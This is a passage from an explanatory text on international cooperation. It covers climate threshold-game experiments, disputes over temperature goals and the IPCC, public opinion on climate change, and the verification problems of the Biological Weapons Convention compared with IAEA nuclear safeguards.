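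The economist Scott Barrett, who worked out the theory behind this, added in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2012) that a known threshold helps only if avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Where the net benefit is smaller, treaties typically achieve only modest emissions cuts, even if everyone knows where the threshold is.

### Testing the dividing line

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play the game in groups of ten, without mentioning climate change to them. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, which stood for cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Each player would go home with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips,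 and with €16 if no one bought any.

Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. When the threshold was known to be 150, eight of ten groups reached it, and in each of the two that failed, one person had given far less than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold itself could be anywhere from 100 to 200, only one of ten groups reduced the chance of disaster at all, to 93%. With both the loss and the threshold uncertain, three groups reduced it, the best of them to 80%. A random draw then set the threshold, and all four of these groups still lost.

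When the threshold was uncertain, the players proposed an average of 166 chips for the group and pledged 158, but bought only 77. Their questionnaire answers suggest that many used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), kept the average at 150 and varied the width of the range. The theory predicted success for ranges narrower than about 16 chips and failure for wider ones, by the same reasoning as in the example above. The loss was €15, and an expensive chip cost its buyer a net €0.95 because €0.05 came back. Dividing 15 by 0.95 gives 15.8. The experiment tested five ranges, with ten groups of ten players for each.

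| Where the threshold lay | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | none | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, while no group in the next two rows had any chance. The success rates in the first and last rows are the same as in 2012, so the new evidence is in the three ranges between them. This evidence fits the prediction closely, although there were only ten groups per range.

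### Warnings halfway through the game

Climate scientists hope to find early-warning signals that part of the climate system is nearing a tipping point, a threshold beyond which change sustains itself. For example, an ice sheet or ocean current may recover more slowly from small disturbances as it nears its tipping point. Such a signal would arrive after years of uncertainty, when governments had already formed habits, so Hurlstone and colleagues built this delay into their game.

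In an experiment in Australia, 240 people played in groups of six. Each player had $40 and decided in each of ten rounds whether to give $0, $2 or $4. If the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others were told that it could be anything from $0 to $240, and some of these received a surprise warning at the halfway point.

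| What the groups knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 61% |

The vague warning had no effect. The precise warning produced a statistically significant increase in contributions, to about the level of the groups that had known the threshold from the start. The chance of success also rose, from 42 to 61%, but that rise was not statistically significant and could have been luck. Most groups stopped near $120, the middle of the new range, which left them with a roughly even chance of disaster. Another $2 from each player would have brought them to $132 and made them safe, but only two groups in ten reached that amount.

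Real warnings might also bring worse news than expected. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 750 people recruited online. Groups of five were first told that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some learned that it lay between 145 and 155. The researchers tentatively compared this to countries that aim for 2°C and then discover that the danger begins near 1.5°C. All the warned groups gave at least 100 tokens, compared with 80% of unwarned groups, but only 36% of the warned groups reached 150.

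Certainty about the threshold helped less when the task was expensive. Every group that knew from the start that it needed 100 tokens succeeded, but only 64% succeeded when they knew they needed 150, three-quarters of all their tokens. This agrees with Barrett's point that knowing the threshold is not enough if staying below it costs too much, and it weakens the 2012 paper's claim that countries would very likely cooperate if scientists could find the threshold.

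### How far players resemble governments

Some features of the experiments make cooperation look easier than it is. The players in Magdeburg were equally rich and faced the same loss. Countries differ enormously in wealth, past emissions and exposure to damage, and a few may expect to gain from moderate warming. Players gave up pocket money that the experimenters had provided, but a government that closes coal mines has to answer to miners and their families, while the main benefits go to people who cannot yet vote. The loss was also immediate and certain once a group missed the target, whereas an ice sheet may take centuries to melt after crossing its threshold.

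Other features of the experiments make cooperation look harder. Groups in the first two experiments made a single decision, while governments meet every year and can respond to one another. In the ten-round Australian game, groups with a very uncertain threshold had a 42% chance of success, compared with almost none in Magdeburg. Governments can also make side deals. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, mention the joint announcement by the United States and China before the Paris conference, which many people saw as an attempt to encourage other countries. The cost of cutting emissions also falls as countries build more solar panels and batteries, while an expensive chip in Magdeburg always cost €1.

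The players' backgrounds may matter less. In *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022) ran a similar game with a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain. They found that people contributed just as much when they did not know the odds as when they did, and concluded that policymakers need not worry too much about this kind of ambiguity. This does not contradict Barrett and Dannenberg, because even the players who knew the odds did not know the threshold itself.

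In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg noted that countries had pledged less at Copenhagen than the 2°C limit required, just as the players in their experiment had, and warned that countries might then do less than they had pledged. They were right about the pledges, but their warning was at most half right. In 2019 the UN Environment Programme projected that the G20, a group of the largest economies, would together do somewhat better than its modest pledges for 2020, although it expected Canada, the United States and several others to miss theirs. Governments may have avoided the laboratory pattern by pledging only what they already expected to do.

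The experiments are therefore a better guide to the logic of the problem than to the numbers, because nobody knows how many degrees of uncertainty correspond to 16 chips. Still, the gap looks very wide. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the Greenland ice sheet would begin to collapse irreversibly at about 1.5°C of warming, with a possible range of 0.8 to 3°C. Early warnings would have to narrow this range a great deal, and they would probably come when the threshold was already near. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that governments should create the penalty themselves instead of relying on a natural one. They pointed to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which made staying outside the treaty costly whatever other countries knew about the ozone layer.

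### Arguments over the goal

In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel argued in *Nature* that governments should drop the 2°C goal. They thought it was effectively unachievable and let politicians appear ambitious while doing little. It also gave governments no guidance on what to do, because a country can control its power stations but not the average temperature of the planet. They added that surface temperature was a poor measure of the stress on the climate, since it had risen slowly since 1998 while the oceans kept absorbing heat and Arctic ice kept shrinking. They proposed a set of "vital signs" instead, including CO2 concentration, ocean heat content and temperatures in the far north.

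The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied that a few years of slow warming are irrelevant to a limit meant to last for centuries. He defended surface temperature because it is closely linked to heatwaves, droughts and other harms, and because scientists can relate it directly to total emissions. Ocean heat would be a worse target because the deep ocean will keep warming for centuries after surface temperatures stop rising, so nobody could stabilise it on a timescale relevant to governments. Warming over the following decade also greatly weakened the argument based on the slow years.

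Their complaint about control is harder to dismiss. A temperature limit has the same weakness as any measure of harm, because whether a government meets it also depends on what other countries do. Its defenders answer that the carbon budget and net zero dates connect the limit to each government's own actions, and many governments have written such dates into law. But a government can still choose a distant date and argue that others should move faster, so the connection is weakest on the question that divides countries most, which is how fast each should cut emissions.

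Around the time of the Paris conference, Reto Knutti and colleagues made a different criticism in *Nature Geoscience*. They accepted temperature as the best quantity for a climate target but objected to the belief that scientists had identified 2°C as safe, because no scientific assessment had ever justified that claim. Scientists can estimate how many reefs or coastal towns the world will lose at each level of warming, but how much loss is acceptable is a value judgement. A farmer in the Sahel and an oil company shareholder could accept the same evidence and choose different limits.

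Defenders of a temperature limit usually argue that it can be useful without marking a natural boundary, just as an agreed speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour makes a town safer. This is a good argument for having a number, but a limit justified this way lacks the advantage that the threshold game seemed to offer. Barrett and Dannenberg suggested that negotiators wanted scientists to determine the threshold because a politically chosen one would not be credible. Drivers also obey speed limits partly because police enforce them, whereas no country is fined if warming passes 2°C.

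Robert Kopp and colleagues (2024) extended the criticism to the language of tipping points. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, they argue that the term lumps together very different processes and conveys urgency without a meaningful basis for action. They consider tipping points too uncertain and abstract to serve as goals for governments, and warn that people confuse them with policy benchmarks such as 1.5°C. Someone who mistakes 1.5°C for a tipping point may conclude that there is nothing left to save beyond it, although every further tenth of a degree does more damage.

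Supporters of the term answer that some risks behave differently from gradual warming. Global Tipping Points, an international research project, argues that these processes go beyond familiar kinds of risk management and need governance of their own. The experiments partly support both sides. Groups cooperated poorly when the threshold was uncertain, as Kopp's argument would suggest. But Hurlstone and colleagues cite another study by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups with an uncertain threshold gave more than groups with no threshold. However, the players in these games had no reason to doubt that a threshold existed, and a sceptical public might react differently.

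### Passing 1.5°C

The Paris Agreement does not define what counts as a breach of 1.5°C. It gives no dates for "pre-industrial", although scientists generally use the average for 1850 to 1900. It also does not specify the period over which to measure warming. The period matters because natural fluctuations can make a single year one or two tenths of a degree warmer or cooler. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C and 2025 at about 1.44°C. The 2024 figure was above 1.5°C, but a single year above the limit did not mean that the world had broken it.

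The IPCC uses a twenty-year average of temperature and dates the crossing of a limit to the middle of that period. The method is reliable but slow. If human-caused warming was 1.36°C in 2024 and continues to rise by 0.27°C a decade, as Forster's team estimated, it will reach 1.5°C around 2029, but the twenty-year average would not confirm this until about 2039. In 2023 Richard Betts and colleagues proposed combining the last ten years of measurements with a forecast for the next ten, which would give an answer almost at once. Governments have not adopted either method.

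They are also not on course for the higher limit. In its November 2025 report, the UN Environment Programme projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if countries carried out their plans in full, and 2.8°C under existing policies. The plans would cut emissions in 2035 to about 15% below their 2019 level, but holding warming to 2°C would require a cut of about 35%, and 1.5°C would require about 55%. The gap has narrowed, however. Negotiators at the November 2026 climate conference noted in a draft text, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), that some projections before Paris had exceeded 4°C. They put expected warming at around 2.6°C with full implementation, slightly above the programme's range. It is uncertain how much of the improvement is due to the agreement, since cheaper solar and wind power would have reduced emissions anyway.

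The limit has meanwhile gained legal weight. Students from Pacific island universities persuaded Vanuatu to seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice, and the UN General Assembly requested one in 2023. In July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that 1.5°C had become the agreed primary temperature goal under the Paris Agreement. They said each country's climate plan must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to that goal. A country that fails in its duties may have to compensate others for the harm if they can show a sufficiently direct link between the failure and the harm. The opinion is not binding, but national courts can draw on it. The small islands had accepted the limit in 2015 without a way to enforce it, and ten years later it helped them make a legal argument.

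The judges added that countries outside the climate treaties still have a duty under general international law to prevent serious harm to the climate. This is directly relevant to the United States, which left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. President Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 framework convention that month. The UN Environment Programme had estimated that the American exit from Paris would by itself add about 0.1°C to its warming projections. In the game, this would be like losing a player with one of the largest endowments, so the others would have to contribute more to reach the same total.

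When governments met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 for COP31, the annual climate conference, they had to decide what to say about the 1.5°C limit, which they now expected to pass. The draft of 19 November expressed concern that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C and promised to limit "both the magnitude and duration" of the overshoot. This would make 1.5°C a level that the world must return to, rather than one it must not cross. Returning would be very hard. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, cooling the world by 0.1°C would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes from the air, more than five years of current emissions.

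According to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, the final draft called for countries to expand carbon capture to billions of tonnes by 2035. Much of that would capture CO2 at chimneys rather than remove it from the air. Equipment that removed a billion tonnes from the air every year would take more than two centuries to undo a tenth of a degree of warming.

The conference ended on 22 November without adopting the text. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reported that the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected that the text did not mention fossil fuels. Three years earlier in Dubai, governments had agreed to "transition away" from them. Accounts differ on who was responsible. Writing for an organisation that supports developing countries' positions, Chatterjee and Kung blame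 the European Union in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) for threatening to walk out when many poorer countries would have accepted the text. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels, and that the European Union had then objected to provisions on trade.

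The trade dispute is over a remedy close to the one Barrett and Dannenberg recommended. The European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, which gives other countries a reason to put their own price on carbon. Many developing countries see this charge as protectionism. Governments can penalize one another without knowing where a tipping point lies, but they have to agree that the penalty is fair.

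Even the rejected draft in Antalya reaffirmed 1.5°C, so the temperature limit was not in dispute. The governments adopted decisions on 36 other items but could not agree on a baseline for adaptation funding, which they had promised in 2025 to triple by 2035. This shows how little a target can mean without an agreed measure, because nobody knows what amount they have promised to triple.

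## Climate change: scientific consensus and public attention

Most of the figures that governments argue over in climate talks come from the IPCC, which reports what scientists agree on and does no research of its own. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and it had 195 member countries when the United States began to leave in 2026. Governments take part in its work from start to finish, unlike in the expert networks that Haas described.

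### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Governments first agree on a chapter-by-chapter outline of each report. They and observer organisations then nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected officers choose authors from the nominees. These volunteers read the published studies and assess the evidence. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes three rounds of review: experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the third. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors cited about 14,000 publications and dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

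The authors use a fixed vocabulary for probability.

| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |

When IPCC scientists cannot estimate the probability of a finding, they state their confidence in it on a scale from very low to very high. The level depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Ten sound studies with similar results might justify high confidence, but two conflicting studies would not.

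The IPCC's standard terms for likelihood let readers follow a finding from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC called it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to very likely. In 2013 it said that humans were extremely likely to have caused more than half of the warming since 1951, and in 2021 it called human influence on the warming unequivocal. The maximum chance of error it allowed therefore fell from one in three in 2001 to one in twenty in 2013. But the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people usually took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, the IPCC's minimum for that term. Their interpretations were closer when the number appeared beside the words.

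Each report has a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line and by consensus. Authors attend the approval session and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments "accept" the chapters themselves as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view without discussing each line, under rules posted by the IPCC (2018).

### What government approval achieves

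A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC report cannot easily call it wrong later. The German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026) describes approved findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise. This helped small island states at the International Court of Justice. The court's 2025 opinion on states' climate duties relied primarily on IPCC reports, according to the Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*.

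Approving an IPCC report makes it harder for governments to deny the science, but it does not commit them to act, and they can still decline to endorse the report. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report, which they could do without claiming that the science was false. The conference welcomed only the report's timely completion.

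Because governments must approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, they bargain over the wording. In 1995 delegates in Madrid argued at length over an adjective before agreeing that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on climate. In 2014 delegates removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income group from a summary, because the groupings might have affected who had to cut emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that governments had removed most of his section of the summary. The material stayed in the full chapters, which few ministers read.

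Governments also bargain over the outlines of IPCC reports, before anyone has assessed the evidence. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025), a Hungarian news report, says that IPCC vice-chair Diana Ürge-Vorsatz accused some delegates of questioning, replacing or deleting terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement".

Some of the IPCC's caution comes from the limits of the science rather than from governments. Its 2007 projections of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because its scientists had no adequate way to model it. The IPCC disclosed this omission, but many people quoted the range as if it were complete. Heavy review also misses some mistakes. In a chapter published the same year, the IPCC stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim that had no sound scientific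 basis.

### The dispute over the next reports

In the six earlier rounds of assessment, governments agreed on a timetable within seven months to two years. The seventh round began in July 2023, but in December 2026 governments still had no timetable for its three main reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs one of the working groups, told Reuters that such decisions normally take "a matter of minutes", according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

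Governments are due to complete their second "global stocktake" in November 2028. This review of progress under the Paris Agreement guides the next national climate plans. Small islands, the European Union and many other countries want all three reports by then. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and others want two of them, on climate damage and on cutting emissions, to be published in 2029. Kenya and China have also asked for more time.

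Supporters of the later date argue that a tight schedule excludes scientists from poorer countries, who struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. Both sides can cite the IPCC's rules. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, has pointed to a rule that IPCC sessions should fit in with related international meetings as far as possible. But an older edition of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* told officials to avoid or minimise overlapping government reviews, which is close to what Saudi Arabia now asks for.

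Some of these countries also have an interest in delay, because without new reports they would face less pressure in 2028 to cut emissions faster. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Dwyer that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the points about inclusion are legitimate. The least developed countries, which have the most to gain from wider participation, want the earlier date, so inclusion is unlikely to be the only motive for delay.

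The dispute has spread to routine business. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that in March 2026 delegates could not approve the records of their last three meetings, partly because they disagreed over whether to name the countries that spoke. Their October session in Addis Ababa ended without a timetable or a budget. On 4 December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable to a meeting in Singapore the following March, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

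American officials stayed away from an IPCC session in China in early 2025. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the IPCC in a memorandum that the Federal Register published as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The United States had been the largest funder, giving an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden. Contributions are now 3.5 million Swiss francs a year, and Skea says the IPCC needs more than 5.8 million unless it cuts spending sharply. American scientists can still write chapters, because observer organisations may nominate them. But the US government will not have approved the next summaries, so it can disown them more easily than the earlier ones.

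### Where the 97% figure comes from

The best-known measure of agreement among climate scientists comes from a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues, not from the IPCC. They collected the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011 that mentioned "global climate change" or "global warming". Volunteers rated whether each abstract accepted that humans were causing the warming. About two-thirds took no position. Of the 4,014 that took a position, 3,896 (97%) accepted human causation.

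Critics objected to leaving out the papers without a position, though most papers in any field do not restate what their readers already accept. Few papers on malaria, for example, argue that mosquitoes carry it. A better objection is that most of the 3,896 papers accepted human causation only loosely or by implication, for example by studying ways to cut emissions. Only 64 said outright that humans had caused more than half of the warming. The raters were also volunteers from a website that rebuts climate sceptics. To check their ratings, the team asked scientists to rate their own papers, and again got 97% among papers that took a position.

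Later work points to an even higher level of consensus. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues examined 3,000 papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical that humans are causing climate change.

### Telling people about the agreement

Many people think climate scientists are far more divided than they are. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed that people who learn of the consensus become surer that climate change is real and human-caused, then worry more about it, and finally support action. They called this the gateway belief model. In their experiment on about 1,100 Americans, a message about the 97% consensus raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points.

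Dan Kahan of Yale Law School doubts that telling people about the scientific consensus leads them to support action. He and colleagues showed Americans a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and varied only his opinion on climate change. People were much more likely to consider him an expert when his opinion suited their values. In another study, the Americans who knew most about science were the most divided over climate risk. Kahan argues that people treat a position on climate change as a sign of which group they belong to, so many of them hear a message about scientists as coming from the other side. He also reanalysed van der Linden's data and found that people who read the message barely differed from the control group in their support for action.

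Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested messages about this consensus on 10,527 people recruited online. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations (d) so that results from different survey questions could be compared.

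| Outcome of the 97% message | Effect (d) | Where the average reader would rank among 100 people who had not read it |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate view of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68th |
| Belief in climate change and its human causes | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52nd to 54th |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52nd |

The message had no direct effect on support for public action, and adding the word "crisis" made no difference. The message worked better on right-leaning people and on those with little trust in climate scientists, perhaps because they had more to correct. These results count against Kahan's claim that identity blocks the message, but support his doubt that it changes what people want from governments. The samples were not representative, and the effects were measured soon after reading and may fade.

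### Belief, concern and priority

People who believe in climate change may not worry about it, and those who worry may still put other issues first. In April 2008, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence of warming. The following January, only 30% called global warming a top priority for the government, the lowest share among 20 issues. The share who told Gallup that they worried about it a great deal fell from 41% in 2007 to 25% in 2011, then rose to 45% in 2017.

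Researchers at the University of Colorado have counted newspaper articles on climate change around the world since 2004. Coverage rose sharply before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, then dropped and stayed low for several years, a pattern much like Downs's issue-attention cycle. It rose again around the Paris conference in 2015 and the school strikes of 2019, set a record around the Glasgow conference in late 2021, and has since declined.

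The share of Americans who told Pew there was solid evidence of global warming had fallen from 71% to 57% by October 2009, even though news coverage of climate change was increasing. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal attributed the decline to the recession, which they argued gave people a reason to doubt a problem that looked expensive to solve.

### Whether attention came before policy

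In Britain, public attention did come before legislation. Ipsos has asked people since the 1970s to name the most important issues facing the country. The share naming the environment rose to 19% in January 2007, during a campaign for a climate law, and the main parties competed to look greener. The House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. By then the financial crisis was taking over the news, but the act created an independent committee that has advised on emissions limits ever since. This fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that institutions can preserve the results of a burst of concern.

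The 2009 Copenhagen climate summit drew a great deal of attention but produced no binding treaty. Climate laws can also pass without an attentive public. In a *New York Times* and Siena College poll in July 2022, 1% of American voters named climate change as the country's most important problem. A month later, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with about $370 billion for energy and climate.

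The school strikes' effect on policy is harder to judge. Greta Thunberg began the strikes alone in Stockholm in August 2018, and organisers counted several million protesters around the world in September 2019. Britain made net zero by 2050 its legal target in June 2019, Germany announced a climate package on the day of the largest strike, and the European Commission presented its Green Deal that December. The British government had already asked its advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, and the Commission had already proposed climate neutrality by 2050 that November, when few people outside Sweden had heard of the strikes. Both were responding to the Paris Agreement and the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. The strikes, and the Green parties' gains in the European elections of May 2019, more plausibly sped up plans that officials already had than prompted new ones.

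### "Twelve years"

On 8 October 2018 the *Guardian* covered the same IPCC report under a headline that included the words "we have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". Protesters shortened this into a slogan, and in January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people feared the world would end in 12 years without action. She later said that nobody should have taken this literally.

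The IPCC's 2018 report *Global Warming of 1.5°C* found that in scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C, CO2 emissions fall by around 45% between 2010 and 2030. It also estimated that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Many people merged these two statements into a date for catastrophe, 12 years away. The report set no such deadline, and 12 years was only the time left until 2030. Myles Allen, who helped write the report, asked protesters in 2019 to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. He said that damage was already under way and that every half degree mattered.

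Nobody has isolated the slogan's effect on motivation, but researchers have studied alarming messages in general. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of eleven messages and exercises on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message increased sharing of climate information the most, by 12 percentage points, but it reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Alarming messages may therefore be better at getting people to share information than at getting them to do tedious work for the climate.

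Attaching a date to a warning also puts credibility at risk. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. They warned that each apparent failure makes people more likely to dismiss the next forecast. In 2030, people who remember the slogan will be able to say that the world did not end, although the report never said it would. CO2 emissions from fossil fuels have also risen since 2018, which is a separate problem for the target behind the slogan.

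### More support than people expect

*Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. The survey found that 69% would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, 86% thought people in their country should try to fight it, and 89% wanted their government to do more.

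The researchers also asked people to guess how many of their compatriots would give the 1%. Our World in Data reports that the average guess was 43%, which is 26 points too low. People in every country underestimated how many others would give.

This underestimate could matter where people act on climate change only if they expect enough others to do so. In that case, 69 willing people in 100 may all hold back if each thinks only 43 are willing. Correcting the mistake costs little, and in American experiments by the same economists, it modestly raised donations to a climate charity.

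But people can say yes to an interviewer without having to pay anything. French drivers rebelled in 2018 against a fuel tax increase of a few cents a litre, and voters in Washington State, which is greener than most of America, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. Andre's survey also did not ask people to rank climate change against other problems. A government could know that 89% of its citizens want more action and still expect to lose the next election over the price of petrol. People's low guesses may partly reflect a realistic view of what their neighbours would do when they had to pay.

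### Party division

Public attention can also divide people along party lines. In 1998 just under half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Between the two polls, Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, became the best-known campaigner on the issue and shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC.

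Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and found that journalists quoted Democratic politicians on climate change more often than Republicans or sceptical scientists. Republican voters grew more sceptical after Democrats became more prominent in the coverage. On this account, Republicans learned their opponents' position from the coverage that campaigners had worked to get.

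Others reply that affected industries created the division. Oil, coal and car companies funded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent the 1990s disputing climate science and opposing the Kyoto Protocol. Meanwhile, Exxon's own scientists had projected global warming accurately, as Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023. Justin Farrell studied 164 American organisations that cast doubt on climate change and found that those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarising material.

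Comparisons between countries support this reply. In a survey of 25 countries published in 2018, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues found that in most of them conservatives were not consistently more sceptical than other people. The link between conservatism and scepticism was strongest in the United States and tended to be stronger where emissions per person were high. If attention alone divided people, conservatives in countries with plenty of climate news but little fossil fuel industry should have become sceptical too.

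The industry account does not fully explain when voters divided along party lines, however. The companies had been campaigning for almost a decade by 1998, when voters in the two parties still agreed about climate change. The companies probably needed politicians to spread their doubts to voters, and politicians had more reason to do so once climate change had become a Democratic cause.

The division made American policy fragile. No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its clean-energy tax credits early. Britain avoided such a division for longer, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which nearly all of her party's MPs had once accepted.

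## Biological weapons: a ban with no agreed measure of compliance

Nearly every government has agreed to a complete ban on biological weapons, but they have no agreed way to tell whether a country is complying. Climate negotiators, by contrast, share a unit for measuring emissions but disagree over how much each country should cut. The treaty banning biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It has no list of banned microbes, no maximum quantities and no inspectors.

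### A test of purpose

Members of the treaty promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, as quoted on *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports on the treaty's meetings, points out that the criterion covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, which a list of banned agents could not do. But anyone checking compliance has to judge why a member holds an agent.

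Suppose a company owns a 1,000-litre fermenter, a steel tank that keeps bacteria warm, stirred and fed. The company uses it to grow *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which farmers spray on cabbages to kill caterpillars. The bacterium that causes anthrax is a close relative, and the same technicians could grow it in a similar tank. Growing it would not necessarily break the treaty, because vaccine developers need anthrax bacteria too. An inspector would have to ask what the bacteria were for and whether the amount fitted that purpose.

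Around 2000, the US defence department studied how easily someone could build a germ factory unnoticed. In Project Bacchus, its staff bought commercial equipment for about $1.6 million, assembled a small plant in Nevada and made harmless bacteria in it. The United States considered this defensive research, but its analysts would probably have been alarmed to find a similar plant in a rival country.

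A person can also use the same strain and skills for a different purpose. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, although a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

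Inspectors can still use the test of purpose to detect a violation. After Iraq lost a war and had to accept UN inspectors, they added up its imports of growth medium, the nutrient that laboratories feed to bacteria. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988 and said it was for hospitals, which used less than 200 kilograms a year. That was almost two centuries' supply of a product that keeps for only a few years. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents. The inspectors didn't need a limit that applied to every country to find that the quantity had no peaceful justification.

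### Limits for plutonium and chemicals

Nuclear inspectors do have a fixed figure, called the "significant quantity". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around it. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the agency's definition as roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. A country with 50 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% therefore has 45 kilograms of uranium-235, or 1.8 significant quantities.

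The significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kilograms, is open to criticism. It allows for manufacturing losses, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Measurement error is also a problem at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, an error of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go unnoticed, so inspectors also use cameras and seals. But the inspectors and the inspected country at least agree on what they are counting.

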